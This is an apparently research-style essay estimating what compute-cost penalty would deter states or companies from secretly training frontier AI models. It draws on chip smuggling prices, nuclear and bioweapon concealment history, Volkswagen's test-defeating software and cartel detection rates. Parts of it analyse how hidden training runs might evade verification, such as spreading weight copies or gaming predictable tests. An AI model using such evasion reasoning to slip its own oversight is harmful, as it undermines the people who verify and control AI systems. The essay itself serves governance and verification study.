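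Buyers may be comparing smuggled chips with Huawei's. At $3 million for eight, a smuggled B300 costs $375,000. The eight to ten Ascends needed to match it in training would cost $160,000 to $200,000, or about $275,000 to $345,000 if the rest of the server adds the same proportion to the price as it does in the United States. The smuggled chip would then be slightly more expensive than its Chinese substitute, and more likely to work. If that comparison sets the grey-market price, the premium reflects the cost of the next-best option, and buyers might pay far more if they had no alternative.

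The buyers also may not want these chips for training. The B300 is among the best chips for running finished models, and much of the demand comes from companies with rapidly growing numbers of paying users. A company can earn money every day from an expensive server that runs models, but a hidden training run brings in nothing until it ends, and possibly nothing afterward. The prices are also for individual servers. Nobody has reported a company paying five times the normal price for the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier run.

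### Buyers with little to hide

Much of the premium covers the risk of breaking American law, which falls mostly on the smugglers. Prices jumped after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026. Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade as long as sellers pay their taxes, and some sellers advertise on social media. A Washington Post reporter found one by asking around at an electronics market. Public institutions in China have reportedly listed restricted chips in their purchase records.

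A buyer in this market is paying for access. It doesn't have to deceive its own government, keep its staff quiet for two years or worry that inspectors will confiscate the model. If a buyer pays five times the normal price, the computing is worth at least that much to it when it faces no punishment. With a 30 percent chance of discovery and a sanction of twice the cost of an open run, the break-even formula would lower that buyer's limit from 5 times the normal price to 2.9 times.

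Reuters's sources said that many Chinese technology companies look for someone else to own the Nvidia hardware they use, because they fear American sanctions. This fits the expectation that large companies with foreign business are sensitive to punishment, but it also shows them reducing the risk without giving up the chips.

### Data centres abroad

Until recently, the easiest way for Chinese companies to get around the restrictions was to rent Nvidia chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia or the Middle East. This was lawful, and they presumably paid close to the market rate, so the penalty was not much above 1. While they could rent, companies had little reason to accept a penalty of two or more, though smuggling also continued.

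Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, trained partly on restricted chips in data centres in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 16 closed the rental route. Ten days later, Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Freedom Bunker. Operators in the region began putting unwanted chips on the second-hand market. The American rental price of a B300 fell to $7.19 an hour, while rents in China rose nearly 10 percent. Chinese grey-market prices were already very high by then, so the rule can't explain most of the increase since the spring.

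American rents provide another way to measure the penalty. At $7.19 per chip-hour, renting eight B300s around the clock for four years costs about $2 million. A Chinese buyer who pays $3 million for the same machine and uses it for four years pays about 1.5 times as much, before electricity and upkeep. Computing is currently expensive for everyone, and the premium over American rent is much smaller than the premium over the American purchase price.

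### The means of companies and states

The largest companies are no longer obviously poorer than the governments that might hide a training run. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle to make about $764 billion in capital investments in 2026, mostly for AI. Meta alone planned at least $115 billion when it announced its budget in January. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that only the United States, China and Russia spent more than that on their armed forces in 2024. China's $47 billion semiconductor fund equals about five months of Meta's planned investment.

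Chinese companies have much less. Goldman Sachs puts the combined figure for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance at $102 billion. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round, in May 2026, and Liang contributed 40 percent of that himself.

The next table compares these budgets with the cost of a 10²⁶-operation run if the actor has to buy every chip. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example cost $1.45 billion at $50,000 each. A twofold penalty raises that to $2.9 billion, a fivefold penalty to $7.3 billion and a tenfold penalty to $14.5 billion.

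| Budget | Size | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's funding round | $7 billion, once | 41% | 104% | 207% |
| Average of four large Chinese companies | $25.5 billion a year | 11% | 28% | 57% |
| Meta, lowest plan | $115 billion a year | 2.5% | 6% | 13% |
| Average of five large American companies | $153 billion a year | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Chinese armed forces (2024) | $314 billion a year | 1% | 2% | 5% |
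| American armed forces (2024) | $997 billion a year | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

A fivefold penalty would use up all the money DeepSeek raised, while the largest American companies could afford a tenfold one. They may not need to buy more chips. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of November, so a 100-day run with a tenfold penalty would occupy about a fifth of that site.

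These companies can't spend the money as they like, because $14.5 billion is too much for a listed company to leave unexplained in its accounts. Most of an army's budget already goes on salaries, weapons and fuel, but a government can raise taxes or borrow for a project. Companies and governments now differ less in wealth than in who can ask how they spent the money.

Hiding a training run would add to the penalty China already pays for less efficient computing. At Horinger's cost of $79,000 per H100-equivalent, a run with a tenfold compute penalty would need about $23 billion of equipment, or 7 percent of China's military spending in one year. Getting the chips would be harder than paying for them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The run would take 290,000 of them, a third of Huawei's production that year.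 Huawei's chairman says the company already can't satisfy demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A run with a twofold penalty would take less than 7 percent of the year's production, and Huawei's other customers might not notice the difference.

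## States that paid for secrecy

China's extra spending on chips has bought self-reliance rather than concealment. The closest precedents for paying to hide something are secret weapons programmes. Several states accepted slower, costlier or smaller programmes because they feared what others would do if they found out. None kept accounts of what secrecy cost, so the figures below are reconstructions, but it is fairly clear how long each government accepted these drawbacks and what made it stop.

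### How often hiding has worked

In his 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang studied known attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. He sorted states by how they pursued the bomb instead of why, as he had in an earlier article, *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017). "Sprinters" build openly and as fast as they can. States in "sheltered pursuit" build while a great power protects them, and "hedgers" develop some of the technology but stop short of a weapon. "Hiders" put secrecy ahead of speed because they think others would stop them. Shaw (2022) writes in a review of the book that they expect "a violent fate if discovered". Hiders therefore accept a penalty to stay hidden.

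MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* reports that 19 states have tried to build nuclear bombs and 10 have succeeded. Six of the successful states were sprinters and three had a protector. *Seeking The Bomb*, a review by Switzer (2024), gives Narang's count of ten hiders, of which only South Africa succeeded. Together these figures imply that all nine states that did not hide got a bomb.

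Hiding can't explain the whole difference, because only major powers could sprint safely, and they also had more money and engineers. Many of the hiders might have failed even without hiding. Narang's model matches more than 85 percent of the historical cases, but Switzer considers it a rule of thumb rather than a testable theory, partly because it counts a state's security fears twice.

A one-in-ten success rate should discourage most governments. Even if the programme cost nothing, a state that expected those odds, and the full sanction every time it failed, would have reason to try only if it valued a bomb at more than nine times the sanction. Some leaders probably overestimated their chances. Others expected a light punishment, and Narang told MIT News that they often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime". Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, stayed in power for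 17 years after Israel destroyed his reactor.

### Iraq's expensive method

Iraq is the best-documented case because UN inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, just before it was due to start operating. Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), Iraq then decided that any nuclear work it did outside international inspection would be done in the utmost secrecy.

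Iraq's nuclear weapons programme concentrated on enriching uranium, or raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Its main method, electromagnetic separation, uses large magnets to sort uranium ions by weight. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and later declassified much of the technology. Iraqi officials knew in 1981 that it was expensive, needed a lot of labour and used uranium inefficiently. But they could build the equipment themselves from goods that weren't on export-control lists, and they thought centrifuges were too difficult for their engineers. Secrecy was therefore only one of several reasons for choosing electromagnetic separation.

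Iraqi officials also told inspectors that they had dropped another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention abroad. Davis and Kay, who had served on the inspection teams, reported this in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* in 1992. Albright attributes the decision more to slow progress, and describes a feud between the scientist in charge and the head of the whole enrichment programme.

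Davis and Kay valued the equipment and personnel used in Iraq's nuclear programme between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion, and estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, was expected to cost $2 billion to $3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy of it further north.

A rough comparison with Osirak, the bombed reactor, suggests that secrecy did not add much to the cost of each bomb. The attack on Osirak cost Iraq $750 million. By Israel's estimate, the reactor could have made about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Tarmiya's planned output was enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, so the capacity to make one bomb a year would have cost $1 billion to $3 billion, or 1.3 to 4 times as much as at Osirak. Iraqi scientists put the reactor's maximum output at 2 kilograms, and if they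 were right, the secret method cost no more per bomb than the reactor. The comparison leaves out the cost of extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

Secrecy and technical difficulty together delayed Iraq much longer. Iraq signed the contract for Tarmiya only in 1987 and began installing separators in January 1990, at about one a month. When the Gulf War began, 8 of the planned 70 were running, and the plant had produced a total of about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, far below weapons grade. Albright estimates that Tarmiya would have produced its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, about enough for one bomb, in 1992 at the earliest. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) concluded that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

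Iraq continued its programme despite the expense and the delay. Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within six months from reactor fuel that was already under international inspection. Inspectors would eventually have noticed that the fuel was missing, but after nine years of paying for secrecy, Iraq was ready to risk discovery to get a weapon quickly. Allied bombing ended the attempt in January 1991.

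Inspectors had not found the enrichment programme before the war. The IAEA regularly visited Tuwaitha, where Iraq did much of the early work, but it checked only nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The importance of Tarmiya was discovered almost by accident. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building there with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. During the first UN inspection, a man who said he had been an engineer on the project fled Iraq and helped the inspectors understand what they had found.

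The method's high cost helped to conceal it. Intelligence agencies and outside experts had overlooked electromagnetic separation, an oversight that Davis and Kay call a major intelligence error. Even after inspectors began to uncover the method, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on something so unpromising. A verifier who assumes that no sensible government would accept a tenfold compute penalty could make the same mistake.

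Iraq's case also suggests that punishment does not always deter. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the enrichment programme, told inspectors that the programme could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. The bombing destroyed one project but apparently made Iraq's leaders want a bomb more.

Events after 1991 are better evidence for inspections. In 2002, Albright worried that Iraq was making steady progress again because inspectors had been absent since 1998. After the American invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. Iraq had continued the programme despite its expense until bombing, sanctions and inspections stopped it.

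### Smaller, undefended and untested programmes

Other states gave up something other than money to keep their work secret. Iran, for example, settled for a much smaller plant. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days earlier, after two or three years of construction. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, while Iran planned about 50,000 at Natanz, its main site. American officials considered Fordow too small to fuel a power station but large enough to make about one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

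If Iran wanted a bomb, it therefore gave up little by building a plant one-seventeenth the size of Natanz. Tunnelling into a mountain was expensive, but it also protected the plant from air attack, so only part of the expense was for secrecy.

Discovery did not end the project either, and the plant at Fordow remained useful to Iran for years. Iran accepted inspections and began enriching uranium there around the end of 2011. It stopped under the 2015 nuclear agreement, resumed in 2019 and continued until American aircraft bombed the site in June 2025.

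Syria gave up protection to keep a nuclear reactor secret. American intelligence officials told Congress in 2008 that Syria had begun building the reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. Strong air defences would have drawn attention to the building, and it had little visible protection when Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. Inspectors in Iraq had likewise found no air defences or multiple fences at Tarmiya. Narang told MIT News that nobody had expected Assad to hide a reactor above ground, and that Assad "came within weeks of the finish line".

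South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and kept them secret until 1993, after it had dismantled them. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, so for most of the programme inspectors had no right to visit its enrichment plant. It also helped that American intelligence watched the Southern Hemisphere less closely. The United States suspected a weapons programme but knew little about it.

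Even so, South Africa had to do without a test. In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted a test site the country was preparing in the Kalahari Desert, and the superpowers pressed it to stop. It settled for a simple bomb design that it could trust without a full test. The government ended the programme in 1989, as the war in neighbouring Angola wound down and the end of apartheid approached. It gave up finished weapons, despite all it had invested in them, because it no longer had much use for them.

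### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for longer than any of these states hid a nuclear one. It signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons, and then expanded the programme. Much of the programme was run within Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian developer of medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until about 1992.

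The convention had no inspectors, so the programme could be very large and still stay hidden. But secrecy required cover institutions and kept scientists from sharing their work freely, which must have caused delays and duplication. There is no reliable estimate of these burdens, but the Soviet government accepted them for two decades, including years when its economy was stagnating.

Evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged slowly. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that credible. Ten years later, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments then pressed Moscow, mainly in private, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that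 the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. By then, the Soviet Union had collapsed and money was running out. Cost may have contributed to the programme's end, but so did exposure, foreign pressure and the fall of the government that had wanted it.

### How long it took others to find out

The earlier detection examples used an assumed discovery rate of 0.6 a year for a project with 200 staff. These five programmes provide a rough check on that rate. The table shows how many years passed before outsiders had convincing evidence, or before the programme ended if they never did.

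| Programme | Years hidden | What gave it away | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 9 (1981–1991) | Nothing before the war | War |
| Soviet biological weapons | 16 (1973–1989) | Defector | Exposure, foreign pressure and state collapse |
| South Africa's bombs | 15 (1974–1989) | Nothing before it ended | Its own government, as threats faded |
| Syria's reactor | 6 (2001–2007) | Foreign intelligence | Air attack |
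| Iran's Fordow plant | 3 (2006–2009) | Foreign intelligence | Nothing for years; bombed in 2025 |

That makes three discoveries in 49 years, or about 0.06 a year, a tenth of the assumed rate. At the lower rate, a two-year training run with a tenfold penalty would have an 11 percent chance of discovery instead of 70 percent. The penalty needed to deter the state in the worked example would rise from about ninefold to about 90-fold.

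The difference per person is even greater. The assumed rate was a 0.3 percent chance per year that each staff member would expose the project. Iraq employed up to 27,000 people. Even if it had employed only a tenth as many on average, that rate would have led to about 70 exposures in nine years. Many of these people presumably didn't know what they were working on, and those who did had good reason to fear the security services. In a dictatorship, staff may be much less likely to expose a secret than the earlier examples assumed.

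Five famous cases are a very small sample, and the dates of discovery are debatable. Counting the South African test site and the post-war inspections in Iraq as discoveries would raise the discovery rate to 0.1 a year and lower the deterrent penalty to 55. Western intelligence agencies also knew about Fordow before their governments announced it.

A more important limitation is that none of these programmes faced the kind of verification that people now propose for AI. Two had no inspectors, and Iraq's inspectors could not search for undeclared plants. The low rate is therefore a reasonable guide to an AI agreement that relies on spies and defectors, but probably too pessimistic for one with working chip registers and inspections.

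### When the hidden method becomes the cheap one

Iraq spent billions on its secret method, but a state starting later could have spent far less. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, are now among the cheapest ways to get bomb material and among the hardest to detect. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials.

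*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage from Kemp that shows how far the cost of enrichment has fallen. The American wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By 2014, a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million and would have fitted in a school cafeteria. Tarmiya's planned cost was 50 to 150 times as high for the same output. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the saving, because a state would also have to pay for years of development before it could build the centrifuge plant.

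Kemp's evidence comes mainly from the history of centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries. He found that 14 had succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2012) show that officials and contractors of the US Atomic Energy Commission thought more than 50 years earlier that a determined country could secretly build a centrifuge plant.

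The political scientist Jacques Hymans disagrees that the bomb has become easy to get. In *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, Hymans (2012) found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 had definitely failed and that the successful ones had usually taken much longer than expected. In an article from the same year, he put the average time to a first bomb at about seven years for successful projects begun before 1970 and about 17 years for later ones. He mainly blames leaders who manage their scientists badly. In his article on Iran, carried by the Rising Powers Initiative, he notes that the country worked for 25 years before it began accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent, which is still below weapons grade.

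Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they seem to. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp accepts that running a research programme is still difficult and that internal weaknesses held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Hymans accepts that most of the science is no longer secret. Neither gives much reason to think that expense deters a determined state. Kemp argues that the expense has largely gone, and Hymans argues that governments persist through delays of a decade or more, though a badly run programme may fail whether or not it is hidden.

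The penalty for a hidden training run could also fall. Kemp would respond by addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of their neighbours or a desire for status. He points out that most countries with the technology, including Italy and Sweden, have not built them.

### Hiding a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its worldwide network of seismic stations and other sensors is already operating. A state can muffle an underground explosion to conceal it, but the penalty is much more digging than an ordinary test requires, and a bigger explosion requires more still.

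The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, assessed this penalty in reports published in 2002 and 2012. The first report said that muffling might reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, but that only one known test, of about 0.4 kilotons, had achieved this. The tester would also have to hide the digging, contain radioactive gas and accurately predict the size of the explosion. That prediction is hardest for a country that has never tested. The committee judged that no state could confidently hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

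Monitoring had improved by 2012. According to the second report, a tester that wanted at most a 10 percent chance of detection had to keep the yield below one kiloton across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

The committees worried mainly about what a state could learn from a test small enough to hide, rather than whether it could afford the digging. The 2012 report concluded that a state would need to test at several kilotons to have confidence in a new type of thermonuclear weapon, and that others would probably detect such tests despite efforts to hide them. Small tests would be more useful to experienced powers such as Russia but would not greatly change the threat to the United States. This reasoning resembles Nitze's criterion of whether a violation matters militarily.

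For AI, the same approach would compare the largest run a state could hide with the smallest run that would give it a dangerous advantage. A fivefold penalty could be enough even for a rich state, if it kept the state's hidden runs below that smallest size. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount.

The 10 percent standard also assumes that a cheater is cautious. The state in the worked example would go ahead even if the chance of discovery were as high as 66 percent, and a state that tests a nuclear weapon keeps what it learns even if others detect the explosion.

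India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and all announced it. American officials have accused Russia and China of carrying out very small secret tests, which both deny. One would expect this if countries could hide only tests too small to be of much use. But the older nuclear powers also had other reasons to stop testing, including decades of test data and good computer simulations.

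### Programmes that ended over cost

If cost deters states, some hidden programmes should have ended because they were too expensive. The clearest example is Iraq's secret project to build a reactor to replace Osirak, which was only part of a larger weapons programme. FAS cites an official account that the project lapsed in 1988 for lack of resources, because uranium enrichment had priority. Cost led Iraq to drop the reactor, but it kept seeking a bomb through enrichment, which was also secret.

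Many other governments gave up secret nuclear work, but expense doesn't seem to have been the main reason. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts nine members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did such work or were suspected of it. He writes that all except Iraq and Syria abandoned it, by choice or after persuasion, well before they had a weapon. He thinks members see a shared security benefit in preserving the treaty, and that deterrence may also play a part.

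American pressure was decisive for Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on the United States for protection. Cost may have influenced Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003 after spending decades on it with little to show. But Libya also wanted relief from sanctions, and the United States had just invaded Iraq.

The historical record probably understates the effect of cost. A secret programme that a finance minister blocked in its first year would leave little for inspectors or historians to find. Outsiders only know why Iraq's second reactor project lapsed because the country lost a war and had to open its files. Shaw makes a related criticism of Narang's study, that it leaves out states that never seriously considered a bomb. If five more governments had begun hidden programmes and quietly stopped because of the expense, the total would rise to 15 hiders, a third of which gave up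 over cost.

Successful secret programs may also be missing from the record, which would make hiding look more dangerous than it is. Such gaps are not very likely for nuclear weapons, because a government that wants to deter its enemies eventually has to let them know or suspect that it has a bomb. But a government could use a hidden AI model for research, espionage or cyberattacks for years without outsiders learning of it.

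### Fissile material and computing

A government with a hidden AI programme would in some ways have a harder task than Iraq did. Iraq switched to an older enrichment method that used separators made from ordinary industrial goods, but a state that can't buy advanced AI chips can't easily make a similar switch. The extra computing in a hidden run also wouldn't bring the lasting benefits that Iraq expected from its spending. Jaffar told inspectors that enrichment would leave the country with trained people and useful industry.

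In other ways, a training run would be easier to hide. Enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves physical traces. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at the Syrian site after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The chips used for a hidden run also do ordinary commercial work, and deleting the run's files leaves no comparable residue. A training run needs far fewer people than the tens of thousands who worked on the Iraqi and Soviet programs.

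Force might also set back a training run less than a nuclear programme. Israel set Syria's programme back to the beginning by destroying one building. An air strike on a data centre would destroy the chips, but the government could have copies of the half-trained weights elsewhere and resume training when it found more computing power. Once training was finished, there might be no site whose destruction would eliminate the model.

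Delay could matter more than any of these differences. Iraq and Iran could tolerate long delays because a nuclear bomb would have been nearly as valuable to them ten years late. An AI model would keep its value that well only if an agreement stopped everyone else from advancing.

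## Companies that hid violations

Iraq spent nine years and billions of dollars on a secret effort to enrich uranium. Companies rarely accept such a burden, because those that break rules usually do so to save money. Past corporate violations are therefore a poor guide to how large a compute penalty a company would accept, but a better guide to how companies judge the risk of discovery and which threats they take seriously.

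### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. The engine kept its nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit during a test, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Volkswagen could have met the American standard honestly with a system that injects urea into the exhaust, but it presumably thought the system too costly and complex for small cars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *VW diesel cheating an 'open secret' within company, report alleges*. The car blog Long Tail Pipe, in *Volkswagen chose dieselgate emissions cheating in 2008* (2015), relays press reports that put the cost at $1,500 per car. Gardner Web's *VW Exec Detailed in 2006 How to Evade Diesel Standards*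 cites a New York Times report in which company sources said Volkswagen had repeatedly rejected engineers' proposals for meeting the standard fairly as too expensive.

Cheating gave Volkswagen a cheap diesel that it could advertise as clean. The car was the first diesel to win the Green Car of the Year award at the Los Angeles Auto Show, according to Goodman's *Why Volkswagen Cheated*.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. At $1,500 per car, it saved at most $885 million. It probably saved less, because some of the later cars in that total already had urea systems, according to the list of repairs in DieselNet's *VW to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US emission violations*.

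Volkswagen paid far more than that after it was caught. According to Arab News' *VW pleads guilty, to pay $4.3bn in ‘dieselgate’* (2017), the $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties was on top of $17.5 billion the company had already agreed to pay. The total of $21.8 billion is about $37,000 per car, probably more than most of the cars cost new.

Complying would have cost Volkswagen $885 million (D), and the sanction was $21.8 billion (S). Volkswagen had already sold the cars when regulators found out, so it kept the income, as in Becker's original model. Hiding the violation cost almost nothing beyond the software. Cheating therefore made financial sense only if the chance of discovery over the life of the scheme was below 0.885 ÷ 21.8, or about 4 percent. If each car also brought in $2,000 of profit that Volkswagen would otherwise have missed, the limit rises to about 9 percent.

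Volkswagen's software was built to pass regulators' tests, so those tests did not reveal the cheating. Researchers in West Virginia instead drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and a Passat 5 to 18 times, according to the Qatar Tribune. Ewing's *Inside VW's campaign of trickery* reports that a $70,000 grant started the research. This is an argument for checking AI chips with instruments that the owner does not control and cannot predict.

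Volkswagen denied cheating for more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, and about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi destroyed thousands of documents. The Qatar Tribune's account suggests that the company's losses would have been serious but not devastating if it had been honest from the start. Past violations gave managers a reason to continue, just as a developer that has used most of the budget for a hidden training run has a reason to finish it.

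Volkswagen admitted the deception only after the EPA threatened to block future sales by withholding approval of its 2016 diesel models, according to The New York Times' *Volkswagen Denied Deception to E.P.A. for Nearly a Year* (2015). The fines came later, and the company survived them. It lost nearly 1.6 billion euros in 2015, its first annual loss in 20 years, but earned 5.1 billion the next year and 11.35 billion the year after.

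### The chance of catching a cartel

The Volkswagen case is famous partly because it ended so badly, so it can't show how often companies get away with cheating. Cartels, in which competing companies secretly agree to keep prices high, provide better data because economists have several decades of convictions to study.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, give the standard estimate of a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year, which is at most 13 to 17 percent. They based it on how long known cartels had lasted. If the authorities catch a constant share of cartels each year, the average cartel's lifetime in years is one divided by that share. Most studies find that discovered cartels lasted five to seven years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of roughly 14 to 20 percent.

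Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, borrowed a method from ecologists, who catch, mark and release animals, then see how many turn up in the next catch. Ormosi treated companies convicted more than once as recaptured animals. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, applied Bryant and Eckard's method to Spanish cases and compared their result with Ormosi's later figures and with estimates by Combe, Park and their colleagues. Ivaldi and colleagues studied developing countries.

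| Estimate | Cases | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184 American convictions, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
| Combe and colleagues | 86 European Commission convictions, 1969–2007 | About 13% |
| Ormosi | 588 firms in EU-wide cartels, 1985–2009 | Mostly 10–20% |
| Park and colleagues | American cases, 1970–2009 | 9–23% |
| Ivaldi and colleagues | Over 200 cartels in developing countries, 1995–2013 | 24% |
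| García-Verdugo and colleagues | Spanish cartels, 2011–2018 | 10.7% |

Most of these estimates share a weakness, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Harrington and Wei explain in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that cartels also collapse by themselves, and that data on how long cartels lasted can't separate collapse from discovery. If cartels end at a rate of 15 percent a year, the yearly chance of discovery could be 15 percent with no collapses, or it could equally be 5 percent with a 10.5 percent chance of collapse. The usual figure is therefore an upper limit on the chance of discovery, and Harrington and Wei conclude that nobody can infer from it how many cartels escape.

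Even the upper limit is much lower than the discovery rate of 0.6 a year assumed in the earlier examples. A yearly chance of 15 percent corresponds to a rate of about 0.16. At that rate, it would take a penalty of about 21 to deter the company with the $4 billion prize if it made up for the penalty by training for longer on the same chips. If its prize also halved with every year of delay, a penalty of about 7 would be enough. The cartel rate may be too pessimistic, though, because a training run needs a data centre and a technical staff, while a cartel needs only a few executives and some meetings.

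A large enough fine can deter violations even when detection is unlikely. García-Verdugo and colleagues cite a rule that a fine deters when it is at least the yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly chance of detection. Volkswagen saved at most about $126 million a year over seven years. At a 15 percent yearly chance of detection, a fine of about $850 million should have been enough to deter it, and the company eventually paid 26 times that. If its managers made this calculation at all, they must have expected a much smaller fine or chance of detection.

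Some evidence suggests that companies weigh these risks. In *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, Bos, Davies and colleagues compared illegal cartels with legal cartels from the past and found that very small and very large price increases were rarer among the illegal ones. We would expect fewer small increases if companies avoid cartels whose profits don't justify the risk. Bos and colleagues call their result the first tentative confirmation that enforcement deters cartels.

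### Fines, prison, informants and inspections

Fines alone have a weak record of deterring corporate crime. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined studies of many kinds of corporate offence, from pollution to price-fixing. Of the 25 average effects it calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Punishment did not have a significant average effect on companies in any group of studies.

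Inspections and other regulatory oversight did somewhat better. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect on average, but 18 that measured correlations found none. The most consistent results came from combining several approaches, such as inspections with punishment. Even then, the average correlation for companies was only 0.11, which means enforcement accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion from 80 effects in 58 studies. Oversight was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and only in some kinds of study.

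These averages may understate what a well-designed sanction can do. Many of the studies were weak, and the stronger designs tended to find smaller effects, but few looked at violations worth billions. One of the exceptions is the American crackdown on bid-rigging in highway construction, where much heavier penalties seem to have reduced bid-rigging, while the number of prosecutions had no consistent effect.

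The evidence on personal liability is even thinner. Across 11 of the studies that Simpson and colleagues combined, punishment had almost no average effect on offending by individual managers. Once a violation has happened, the threat of personal punishment may also encourage a cover-up. American prosecutors indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees, and the charges against the company included obstruction of justice.

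Informants are more promising. Many competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, which gives each member a reason to distrust the others. In a laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, high fines strongly deterred cartels under this rule even with no chance of outside detection. Without the rule, the probability of detection mattered more. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* reports that paying whistleblowers worked even better and that prices fell to the competitive level.

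Real companies have more to lose than experimental subjects, and they seem slower to confess. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) found that 20 years of American cases were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. But 80 to 90 percent of American leniency applicants came forward only after the Justice Department had started investigating, so inspections and confessions seem to depend on each other.

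Employees sometimes expose violations, but many can know about one without exposing it. The American part of an international cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, came to light because an employee of Archer Daniels Midland helped the FBI record the cartel's meetings. At Volkswagen, the emissions cheating was reportedly an open secret, but it was outside researchers who exposed it, after the cars had been on sale for six years.

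Paying whistleblowers could lower the penalty needed to deter a hidden training run. If a reward doubled the yearly chance that any one employee exposes the project, from the 0.3 percent assumed earlier to 0.6 percent, the penalty needed to deter the company with a steady prize would fall from 5.8 to 2.9. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them.

### The fines that AI developers face

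Developers that break current AI laws risk much smaller losses than Volkswagen suffered. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, such as making a false statement or failing to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

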